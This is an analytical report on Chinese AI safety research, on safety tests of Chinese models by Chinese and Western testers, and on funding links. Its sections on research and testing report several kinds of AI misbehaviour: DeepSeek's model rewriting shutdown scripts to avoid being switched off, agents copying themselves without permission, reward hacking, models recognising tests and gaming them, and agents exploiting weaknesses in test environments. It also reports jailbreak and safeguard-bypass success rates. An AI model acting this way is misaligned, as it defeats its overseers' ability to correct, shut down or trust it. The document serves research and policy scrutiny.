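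One team found that more capable agents were more open about breaking rules, and the other found that they were better at hiding it. Both could be right, because reasoning ability isn't the same as overall capability and the teams used different tests. The disagreement is mildly reassuring about the research, since people who were only repeating a received view would be more likely to agree.

Fudan researchers also did the best-known Chinese work on self-replication, testing whether AI systems could copy themselves without human help. The title of their December 2024 paper states that frontier systems "have surpassed the self-replicating red line". The usual criticism is that a system that can copy files can't necessarily escape. A dangerous system would also have to make copies without being told to, and keep them running on machines that people couldn't simply switch off.

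The Shanghai AI Laboratory addressed the first half of that criticism in 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the lab's researchers designed two situations in which an agent might decide for itself to replicate: a spike in the load on a system and a cut in the agent's own operating resources. They separately scored whether the agent noticed a need to act, formed the intention to replicate, made the copy, and checked that the copy had served its purpose. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

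This is a real advance on asking whether a model can copy itself, and the result could easily have been zero out of 21. But the two situations aren't equally worrying. A competent engineer might start another copy of a program when demand rises, and an agent that does so without permission may just be overeager. An agent that copies itself because someone is taking away its resources looks more like the danger the field describes. None of the four stages tests whether a copy would survive an operator's attempt to delete it, which was the second half of the criticism.

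Company engineers have run into related problems without looking for them. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville reviewed Chinese developers' technical papers. The developers disclosed that some agents had exploited network access left open in their test environments and that some had crashed internal infrastructure. No company reported that an agent had broken out of a properly secured environment or harmed anyone else's systems.

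All of these companies struggle with reward hacking, in which a model games its score. DeepSeek has tried to curb this in its agents. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on how to reward coding agents reliably. The team called reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective".

The Qwen team's finding that reward hacking is "inevitable" is among those in the Chinese record that owe least to Western persuasion. Reward hacking was a commercial problem in the team's own agents, and would have been one even if Western researchers had never written about AI safety. The team also reported this finding despite a strong incentive to say it had solved the problem. However, "inevitable" is a stronger word than any set of experiments can justify, and a developer might still reduce reward hacking to a level where it hardly matters.

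The lack of worse incidents in these papers is much less informative because the companies publish so little. The research firm SemiAnalysis found model-specific safety results for only 31 of 857 releases by nine Chinese developers, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

### Why safety training wears off

The most theoretically ambitious of these papers, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), tries to explain why alignment is fragile. A developer first trains a language model to predict enormous amounts of text (pre-training), then trains it on a much smaller set of examples to be helpful and refuse harmful requests (alignment). Earlier researchers had shown that a little further training (fine-tuning) can undo the second stage, sometimes even when the new examples are harmless. Ji, Wang and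 their colleagues all work at Peking University, and Yang Yaodong is the senior author.

Their explanation relies on a known equivalence between prediction and compression. A program that predicts text well can also store it in less space, so one can treat a language model as a compression program with limited room. If it must compress one huge dataset and one tiny one, it does best overall by favouring the huge one. When a third dataset takes up some of the room, compression of the tiny one worsens most.

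The researchers turned this into a theorem. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses the pre-training data and the alignment data, let k be the number of times larger the pre-training data is, and let l be the amount of new data relative to the alignment data. Then

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pre-training data is 1,000 times as large, the model loses its alignment roughly 1,000 times as fast as it loses its general knowledge of language. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the weak one stretches much further. They call the property "elasticity".

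They tested it in two ways. In the first experiment, they gave three of Meta's Llama models alignment-style training in three steps and saved a copy after each step. They then trained later copies to imitate the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies to imitate later ones. If models tend to return to their earlier behavior, training later copies to imitate earlier ones should be easier than the reverse. It was easier in all 27 comparisons, measured by how well the models predicted the answers they were learning.

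On the safety data, the error was 0.3% to 5.4% lower in the backward direction for the two Llama 2 models, and 3% to 17% lower for Llama 3. The table has no error bars, so the smallest gaps may be noise, although noise wouldn't favour the same direction 27 times. A more serious worry is that the two directions involve different texts. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, the backward error would be lower even if the models had no tendency to spring back.

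The second experiment doesn't have this problem. The researchers trained Llama 2 and Google's Gemma on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. Models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but declined faster and ended up worse. After the initial drop, the decline levelled off, as one would expect if the models had nearly returned to their original state.

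The effect also grew with scale. Alibaba's Qwen models fell faster at 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than at half a billion, and versions of another model, TinyLlama, fell faster the more pre-training they had received. If this trend continued, the best models would be the hardest to keep safe. But the largest model in either experiment had 13 billion parameters, and leading Chinese systems now have around a trillion, so the trend would have to hold far beyond the sizes tested. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and that they lacked the resources to test the whole process from pre-training onwards.

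The paper extends a Western finding. It does better than most endorsements on Barnett's test of whether the follower had a real chance of disagreeing, because the second experiment could have shown that safety training was robust. The researchers borrowed the question, most of the models and several of the datasets, but they ran the experiments themselves and offered an explanation that others can try to disprove. But they confirmed only that a method is weak, so someone who thinks AI poses no serious danger could accept every result.

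The weakness matters a great deal for open-weight models, and other Chinese researchers have worked on it. A team at South China University of Technology trained models to answer dangerous questions with something irrelevant, so a request for bomb-making instructions might produce instructions for making coffee. If an attacker then tries to retrain such a model to comply, the retraining damages its ability to follow any instructions, leaving the attacker with a model of little use. AI Safety in China reported that the method beat alternatives on several benchmarks.

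Researchers at Peking and Tsinghua universities argued that existing ways of making a model forget dangerous knowledge only suppress it, whereas their own method erases it so thoroughly that retraining can't bring it back. Elasticity gives some reason to doubt this, since a model that has seen the knowledge in pre-training should tend to return to it. But the method might avoid this problem because, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it changes the model's internal representations irreversibly. An outside laboratory could test the claim fairly cheaply by trying to retrain the model.

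### Models that design proteins

Some Chinese biosecurity research has tested a Western safeguard and found it inadequate. Protein models, which do for proteins roughly what language models do for text, can help design medicines but could also help design toxins. Researchers from Peking, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang universities, with colleagues at Stanford and Princeton, compiled a set of 429 toxic and viral proteins whose effects other scientists had confirmed by experiment. They then tried to make widely used models, including the American model ESM3, reproduce these proteins.

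The attacks worked up to 70% of the time in the worst case, despite the models' safety filters, and the average was presumably lower. All 429 proteins were already known, so an attacker would learn little from a model that reproduced one that they couldn't find in a library, and they would still have to make the protein. The result shows that the filters are weak more than it measures how much the models would help a terrorist.

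It still corrects an assumption many people would like to make, and it concerns the kind of risk Chinese officials find easiest to accept. Tests like this one can show whether the biological safeguards the IDAIS signatories asked for in London work. However, because it has American co-authors, it can't count as a purely Chinese check on an American product.

A separate group at Zhejiang University built a map of how harmful and safe proteins relate biologically, and used it to steer models away from the harmful ones. Most safety training relies on people's judgements of a model's answers, but few people can tell from a protein sequence whether it is dangerous. The researchers reported that their method made three protein models safer without impairing their useful abilities. Of the papers described here, this one has the best claim to have started a new line of research, although it adapts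 a training technique from language models.

### Testing Western claims or borrowing Western questions

The newsletter AI Safety in China summarised ten technical papers in its editions on research from mid-2025 and early 2026. Judging by the summaries, six mainly offer a method or tool, such as a monitor for agents or a way to recover after an agent fails. One describes an attack that hides malicious code in the add-ons that coding agents use. The attack succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 11% for a cruder version. The other three, the studies of agents in dilemmas, self-replication and proteins, measure whether models show a dangerous ability or tendency.

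None of the ten papers set out to repeat a particular Western experiment. The sample is small, and the editors picked papers they found interesting, which probably made them less likely to include replications. Computer scientists everywhere get more credit for a new method than for checking an old result, so a Western sample might look similar. But if these papers are typical, perhaps a third of Chinese safety research tests a claim about risk, and very little of it is strict replication.

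Evidence that Chinese researchers borrow from Western work is easier to find. Labenz describes recent Chinese papers as nearly one-to-one counterparts of Western ones. He pairs a benchmark for deception with Apollo Research's work, and a paper on "evaluation faking" (models behaving differently when they notice a test) with research at Anthropic. A paper with Zhou Bowen as senior author cites Guaranteed Safe AI, a Western research programme, in its opening paragraph. When Tsinghua launched an AI safety hub in July 2026, the researchers' slides showed the logos of several Western safety organisations as prior work and inspiration. Labenz may overstate the resemblance, because he went to China looking for common ground and pairs are easier to notice than papers with no counterpart, but he is unlikely to be mistaken about the logos.

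One of Labenz's examples shows how hard it is to tell whether researchers developed an idea independently or borrowed it. At an event alongside the Shanghai conference, he saw a talk on models built from many specialised parts, called experts. The researchers proposed to gather a model's dangerous abilities into a few experts that people could then switch off. Labenz thought this was essentially the same idea as one that the American companies AE Studio and Anthropic published that month, and that the Chinese team had developed it independently. That is possible, but the American work built on a public 2024 paper that the Chinese team may also have read.

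A few ideas more clearly originated in China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory created a benchmark that scores models on Chinese values such as harmony, as well as on standard tests of harmlessness. Zhou Bowen has promoted a "45-degree line", the principle that safety should rise as fast as capability, and his laboratory has trained a model with this principle in mind. Labenz found the idea central to Chinese discussions. It is more useful as a slogan than as a measurement, because the slope of the line depends on how many points of safety one counts as equal to one point of capability.

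Chinese researchers have also taken up the field's questions without adopting all of the beliefs behind them. Labenz asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the probability of doom over lunch, and whether they read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed American scenario about runaway AI. The professor said no to both, called the scenario "too political", and asked whether Americans really did that. One conversation can't show what Chinese researchers believe, but it is a reason not to count each of the 700 papers as an endorsement of the field's central claim, since a person can study how agents deceive their testers because it is an interesting technical problem.

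Western research influences which dangers Chinese laboratories look for, so if the Western field has overlooked something, the Chinese field may well overlook it too. But Western research doesn't determine what those laboratories find, so their results still have some value as evidence. The Shanghai researchers could have reported that none of their 21 models tried to replicate, and the Peking University team could have reported that safety training lasts.

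Individual models sometimes passed these tests, but none of the papers described here concluded that a danger reported by Western researchers was absent. This might be because the dangers are real, or because researchers who find nothing tend not to publish. In the second case, the successes deserve the lower ratio from the five-laboratory example. Other researchers' successes would be more convincing if a Chinese laboratory tried hard to reproduce a famous Western result, failed, and published the failure.

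## Safety tests of Chinese models

Safety tests show how a model responds when someone asks it to write attack code or help with a dangerous virus, whereas a company can sign a safety pledge without changing its model. Outsiders can often run these tests without the company's permission.

Safety tests measure a model's behavior, not its developer's intentions. A developer who fears biological weapons and one who only wants to pass an inspection might train their models to refuse the same questions and get the same score. The results also depend on who sets the tasks, since a tester who asks only about hacking won't learn whether a model deceives people. And a model that does well on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) may be less useful in a real laboratory or attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this last problem an "evaluation gap", in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's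 *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

Some models also notice when a scenario is a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. This awareness could distort results in either direction, because a model might behave better when it thinks it is being tested, or misbehave because it thinks the scenario is fictional and no one will be harmed.

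### Concordia AI's risk monitor

The broadest public results from a Chinese tester come from Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and its first report, on the third quarter of 2025, included models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers. The platform scores each model on its capabilities and on how safely it behaves, then combines the two scores into a Risk Index. Capable models with poor safeguards rate as the riskiest.

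According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the highest Risk Index on record rose over the previous year by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for hacking, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control. A record high can never fall, and a single careless developer can raise it, so these increases are less alarming than they sound.

The best score on a benchmark for exploiting software vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year. Four models outscored human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time.

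Concordia AI also tried 31 kinds of jailbreak, which are tricks for getting a model to answer questions it should refuse. Only OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80 out of 100. The risk from both families also stayed low in all four areas. For the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, the risk of misuse rose and then fell. Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology. The sharp increase in loss-of-control risk came from xAI's Grok, an American model family.

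Concordia AI is based partly in Beijing and has no patriotic reason to put two American companies at the top, which makes that result more believable. But other groups created most of the tests. Stanford researchers created one of the hacking benchmarks and Meta another, and the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco helped create the tests of weapons-related knowledge and honesty. Concordia AI made the measurements itself, but if one of these benchmarks exaggerates the danger, Concordia AI's results will too.

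The platform's evidence is weakest on loss of control. It relies partly on the honesty test, on which only four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or plans. That is reasonable, but a model can give false answers under pressure without any tendency to escape its operators.

Concordia AI's report on the first quarter of 2026 concluded that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety from loss of control had stagnated. This is consistent with the actions of Moonshot and Z.ai, which both made sacrifices that year over concerns about hacking but not over loss of control. Developers can also improve misuse scores by training a model to refuse more questions, but they have no equally simple remedy for deception.

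Concordia AI announced in August that risk indices had risen severalfold in the platform's second version, launched in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The increase is hard to compare with the 17% to 50% of the first report, because the new version may use harder tests or a different formula. But AI progressed rapidly that summer, so at least some of the increase is probably real.

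### CAICT's anonymous results

CAICT has run its own safety benchmark since April 2024. Companies register their models for testing, and CAICT issues certificates. The original version covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications.

In July 2025, CAICT published its assessment of 15 models that write code: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's and two of DeepSeek's. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". ChinAI points out that CAICT mostly keeps its results anonymous, so a programmer choosing between these models can't tell which two were rated high risk.

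CAICT also found that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content at three times the previous rate when testers tried to coax it into doing so. In a joint test with the payments company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on "sensitive" categories, and called this a new kind of content risk. Tests like the second one may mostly concern politics and provide little evidence about weapons or loss of control.

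The benchmark moved closer to the Western field's concerns on 10 February 2026, when CAICT released version 2.0. The new version added a frontier safety category, which includes deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added categories for agents and for industries such as energy and finance. Three months earlier, CAICT's researchers had ranked loss of control over AGI below data leaks.

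*AI Safety in China #26* reported that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks. The first results that year were for agents that run on people's own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many couldn't reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Until CAICT publishes results on deception or loss of control, its new category is mainly a pledge to test for them.

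CAICT's negative findings are more credible than its certificates because it has two reasons to be lenient. It belongs to a ministry that wants Chinese industry to adopt AI, and it needs companies to keep volunteering. It probably wouldn't have rated 11 of 15 domestic models as medium or high risk unless the faults were fairly obvious.

### A test that DeepSeek paid for

The most detailed Chinese test of a single model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026). DeepSeek commissioned it for a fee agreed in advance, and Concordia AI states that DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings. Concordia AI tested the model through its online interface, with and without guardrails (filters around the model), and compared it with the model's April version, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

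They concluded that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas they tested. It could help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help with laboratory work that has both peaceful and military uses. Its attempts at manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's, and it avoided harmful persuasion more often, though still clearly less often than the other models.

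In tests for loss of control, the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods. However, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The testers warned that the model often recognised this kind of benchmark as a test, so neither figure is a good estimate of what it would do in ordinary use. They also noticed that the model had some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment.

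Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

The drug trials that Goldman cited are a reason to be careful with an assessment that DeepSeek paid for. DeepSeek picked the tester and can pick a different one next time. But the report contains plenty that is unflattering to DeepSeek, and the 40% figure is about the most embarrassing kind of result a developer could receive. The conclusion that the model is less dangerous than its rivals is the part that deserves an outside check, since it is what a client would most like to hear.

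### American and British tests

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of its national standards agency. In May 2026, CAISI judged the first version of DeepSeek V4 Pro to be the most capable Chinese model so far, but about eight months behind the leading American models, and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index showed a steady gap.

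Much of the argument is about which tasks to use. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks are private, according to a Russian-language report on its method, and the gap was largest on those two. On one of them, a hacking test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek about 32%. On a public test of advanced science, DeepSeek scored 90%, one point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI's critics object that nobody else can reproduce the private results, but private tests have the advantage that a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. Without access to the questions, outsiders can't tell whether the private tests revealed a weakness that public benchmarks miss or simply favoured American models.

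The UK AI Security Institute tested much the same models and found that the gap was narrowing instead. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Testers from two closely allied governments therefore disagree about whether the gap is widening or narrowing, which is a good reason not to rely on either figure alone.

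The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published their results about a week after the model's release. In the first test, they gave models 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measured how far each got towards taking control of a target system. The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The results below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the same overall scores for Kimi K3 and the American models.

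| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the Chrome test | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Vulnerabilities that led to full control, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 was well behind, but it completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. According to Thorbecke, the US-based group Frontier Security also reported that Kimi K3 had got around the limits of a test environment.

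Researchers at FAR.AI, an American non-profit, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's built-in safeguards in May. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards 98% to 100% of the time on questions about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. A published jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the new one, which suggests the company hadn't checked for it.

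In *Red Lines*, published by the Center for a New American Security in June, Daniel Remler assessed seven Chinese developers and concluded that their models could already contribute meaningfully to hacking. He also wrote that agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. CAISI had published the same figure for an older DeepSeek model in September 2025, so this probably isn't a second measurement.

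Remler writes about American national security and blames many of the risks on the Communist Party's control of Chinese companies. Coefficient Giving, the dominant donor in AI safety, paid for his report, though the think tank says it keeps full editorial control. His best argument, which doesn't depend on politics, is that testers should measure what Chinese models can do rather than how far behind they are, because a model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous even if an American one could do it faster. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is a good example.

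### Where the two sides agree

| Tester | What they tested | Dangerous abilities | Safeguards | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | 15 coding models, July 2025 | Not reported separately | 11 of 15 models at medium or high risk | Under a ministry that promotes AI |
| Concordia AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | Some help with hacking and biology, but below the best models | Much weaker under attack | DeepSeek paid |
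| CAISI and the UK institute | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Well behind US models, but able to attack weak networks | Didn't block hacking | CAISI's government is China's main rival |
| Struppek and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro, first version | Not the subject | Failed 98% to 100% of the time | A safety group looking for weaknesses |
| *Red Lines* | Seven developers, June 2026 | Meaningful help with hacking | DeepSeek agents easily misled | Focused on the threat from China |

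Chinese and American testers both found that Chinese models can help hackers and that their safeguards often fail when someone tries to get around them. Both also found that the Chinese models they compared with American ones trailed the best American models. Their agreement on safeguards is the most valuable. American testers might be expected to criticise Chinese products, but CAICT and Concordia AI had reasons to be lenient and still reported serious weaknesses. Chinese testers may withhold some bad results, but that does little to weaken the ones they publish.

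The test results still don't measure the same thing. DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards failed almost every time in May, while the August version kept some of its protection in Concordia AI's tests. DeepSeek may have improved the model, as Concordia AI found, or the two groups may have used attacks of different strength.

The Western tests described here mainly covered hacking, weapons and general ability, so they offer much less to compare with Chinese findings on loss of control. The evidence that Chinese models interfere with shutdown or try to copy themselves comes mostly from Concordia AI and Chinese laboratories. A Western institute could repeat the shutdown test on DeepSeek's model fairly cheaply. If it found a rate close to 40%, it would be a rare Western confirmation of a Chinese result on loss of control.

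Testers in the two countries apply opposite standards to political content, so a model that passed one side's test would tend to fail the other's. Remler counts a model's growing alignment with the Communist Party as a threat, while Chinese regulators count departures from the Party's values as a risk.

### Open weights

Most of these Chinese models have open weights, so anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing or run it without the developer's online filters.

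Concordia AI's 12% shutdown figure applies to DeepSeek's model with guardrails around it. Someone who runs the downloaded weights without guardrails gets the version that rewrote the scripts 40% of the time. Concordia's testers noted that a model with weaker dangerous abilities can still be riskier to release. Their first monitoring report found open and closed models about equally safe overall, except in biology, but it covered models as their developers released them, not after someone had removed the safeguards.

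Chinese developers argue that release also helps defenders. According to The Standard, they say security teams can inspect an open model, modify it and use it for defensive work, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. Outsiders can also check safety claims about an open model without the developer's permission, and the developer can't quietly alter a copy that someone has already downloaded.

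There is also a political case for open release. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping urged his audience at the Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports. According to Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts*, he presented Beijing as the world's benefactor in open-source AI. Free models appeal to countries that can't build their own, and they win Chinese companies users abroad. China would probably favour open release even without the safety arguments, though that doesn't make those arguments wrong.

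The argument that open models help defenders is strong for today's models, because a company without a large budget can use the same tool as its attackers, and the attackers often had other options. The argument is weaker for biology, where defenders can't patch the human body like software, and it gets weaker as models improve. If open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, a dangerous ability that an American company keeps behind safeguards will be available without them about half a year later.

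Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, argue that open models don't urgently need regulation now but that a jump in capability could quickly change this. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, they want a permanent centre to assess the risks of open models and sort the models into three tiers, with the top tier for highly capable models that would pose a serious threat if malicious people obtained them. They also point out that China has no adequate way to track where its open models go after release.

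The Wire China suggests that limits on open release may now be necessary. The government had not imposed such limits by late October, when Concordia AI judged that China's new AI export controls wouldn't end the release of open weights. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material from its next model's training data is a possible compromise.

### Do companies that signed pledges have safer models?

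The published tests can't show whether companies that signed the Seoul commitments make safer models, partly because so few Chinese companies signed. In the first monitoring report, misuse risk rose early and then declined for the models of MiniMax, which signed, and for those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which didn't. In the British and American test of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, made by the signatory Z.ai, scored lower than Kimi K3 on hacking, but that result measures ability, and a model can score low because it is safe or because it isn't very good.

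In November, Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's model, with its guardrails on, was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models it tested. These presumably included Z.ai's GLM 5.3, so DeepSeek, which hadn't signed the Seoul commitments, did no worse than a company that had. But this is only one comparison, and it would favor DeepSeek if the other models ran without guardrails.

The Chinese industry pledge is even harder to assess. DeepSeek signed it, and Zhipu and Alibaba very probably did, so CAICT's test of their 15 coding models has no non-signatories to compare them with. Any difference would not be visible anyway, because CAICT's scores are anonymous. Measuring the pledge's effect would require named safeguard scores from the same test for models released before and after each company signed, and enough companies to separate the effect of signing from that of having more money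 or staff.

DeepSeek's model became substantially safer between April and August 2026, although the company had not joined the Seoul commitments or, as AI Frontiers noted, the second round of the Chinese pledge. Whether a company signs a pledge may therefore explain little about how safe its models are. FAR.AI had published its nearly perfect success rate against the earlier version in May, and that public embarrassment may have done more to improve the model's safety than a pledge would have.

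## Money, people and ideas shared with Western safety organisations

Western AI safety donors don't appear to have paid the Chinese professors, companies or officials who have endorsed the field's claims. The view that China lies outside the donors' network is therefore mostly right about money. It is less true of the people who connect the two sides, some of whom came from Western safety organisations, and it is mostly wrong about ideas.

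### Western money

The clearest financial link is through IDAIS, the meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists sign joint statements. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum, which organises the meetings, "to support its work on AI policy". The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two more grants, of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, both specifically for IDAIS. Open Philanthropy, the field's dominant donor, supplied 72% of the $1.6 million in these four grants.

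Neither donor reports paying any signatory, and a Turing Award winner is unlikely to have signed in return for a few days at Ditchley Park. But the organiser has some say over the guest list, and so over whose agreement gets published. Packard's money came too late to affect the guest lists for the first three meetings. No one has shown that the Chinese signatories have financial ties to the Western network, but the organisation that brings them together has such ties.

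The same donor, Coefficient Giving, supports some of the Western groups that test Chinese models. It funded *Red Lines*, the American report on seven Chinese developers, and it funds FAR.AI, whose researchers broke through DeepSeek's safeguards in May 2026. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists it as a principal supporter, along with Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's assessment later that year. FAR.AI and Concordia AI both found that DeepSeek's safeguards gave way under attack, and they were at least working for different clients.

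The funding for the rest of Concordia AI's work is harder to establish. In its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI stated that no government or political group funded it and that it had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It named no companies or donors. It did not say whether a foundation, Western or otherwise, covers part of its budget, and it doesn't seem to have clarified this since.

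A large Western grant would make Concordia AI's agreement with the Western field less informative. By contrast, its consulting fees from Chinese companies give it a reason to think well of them, though its unflattering findings about DeepSeek suggest that it can resist this. Still, a group so central to the evidence ought to publish a list of its funders.

There is no known grant from Coefficient Giving or Packard to safety researchers at a Chinese university, but nobody seems to have looked systematically, so such grants may exist. Papers usually acknowledge their funders, so someone could largely settle the question by checking the 700-odd papers in Concordia AI's database.

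### Chinese money

ChinaTalk found that independent AI safety work in China had "basically no money", yet Chinese researchers publish 50 to 60 frontier safety papers a month. Most of these researchers aren't independent in ChinaTalk's sense. They work at universities, state laboratories and companies, and can study safety without a safety grant. The best example is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which publishes more safety papers than any other institution in China. Elmgren and Guest (2024) write in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* that the laboratory mainly aims to support Chinese industry and achieve technical breakthroughs.

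The grants that do mention safety have been small. The National Natural Science Foundation of China is a major state funder of basic research, and CGTN (2026) reports that it has spent 460.8 billion yuan (about $66.7 billion) on some 880,000 projects in 40 years. By May 2024, Concordia AI had found three of its calls for proposals that included some safety work:

- 3 million yuan for six research topics, two of which covered the alignment and testing of large models
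- 20 million yuan for eleven topics, one of which covered poisoned data, backdoors and similar attacks
- 2.6 million yuan per project, with the phone company China Unicom, for nineteen topics, one of which combined speech synthesis with value alignment

If the foundation divided the first two sums evenly between topics and funded one project on the speech topic, safety would have received about 5.4 million yuan, or $750,000. That is less than half of what the Safe AI Forum received from the four Western grants. Some of it may not have gone to frontier safety, since "value alignment" can mean alignment with the Party's values.

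Programme titles can also mislead. In 2026 the foundation invited proposals for a major research plan on "interpretable" AI, which sounds like safety work because interpretability research might reveal what a model is planning. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) lists about nine projects worth 22 to 30 million yuan in total. The eleven topics include fusion reactors, pathology and aircraft engines. None has safety in its name, and the closest to safety is a theory of how neural networks work.

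The government's larger AI programme is harder to assess. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) announces a funding round that opened in June, but applicants have to log in or contact the university to see the research topics. It is therefore unclear how much safety work the programme includes, if any.

Companies publish even less. In December 2023 a senior vice president of Ant Group claimed that nearly 20% of its technical staff working on large models focused on ethics. Concordia AI couldn't verify this, though it noted that Ant employees had written most of an international standard on the security of language models. Ant also pays for outside research. NYU Shanghai's *2026 CAAI-Ant Group Research Fund (AGI Special Program)* (2026) lists funding of 300,000 yuan (about $43,000) per project but doesn't specify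 how much is for safety.

Chinese safety research therefore depends mostly on the Chinese state and Chinese companies. Both have their own interests, but neither obviously gains when a laboratory reports that AI models copy themselves without permission. At least for this research, the sceptic's explanation that people found danger because donors paid them to look for it doesn't work well.

### People who belong to both sides

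Brian Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he founded Concordia AI. SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government website, describes him as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. He has also advised the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.5 million in general support for the Centre, so Tse is formally connected to an Open Philanthropy grantee, although an affiliate may not be paid.

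His colleague Kwan Yee Ng has closer ties to the Western field. According to the Bush China Foundation's *Kwan Yee Ng*, she was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Nick Bostrom and others developed much of the early case that AI could threaten human survival. She then worked at Peking University, where she took a master's degree. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng* lists her as a research affiliate. She also gave the talk *AI Policy in China* at a FAR.AI event.

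Tse and Ng's agreement adds little to that of the organisations they came from, because anyone could have predicted from their CVs that they would take the risks seriously. This is true even if they thought hard about the risks and reached their own conclusions.

The senior scientists, by contrast, formed their ties to AI safety after their training, mostly through joint writing. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin all earned doctorates at American universities, but well before AI safety was a field, so their teachers can't have passed on its beliefs. Singer and colleagues note that Yao and Xue co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Yoshua Bengio, which warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Yao was also involved in the IDAIS statements and the international safety report, so treating the three as separate Chinese endorsements would count him three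 times.

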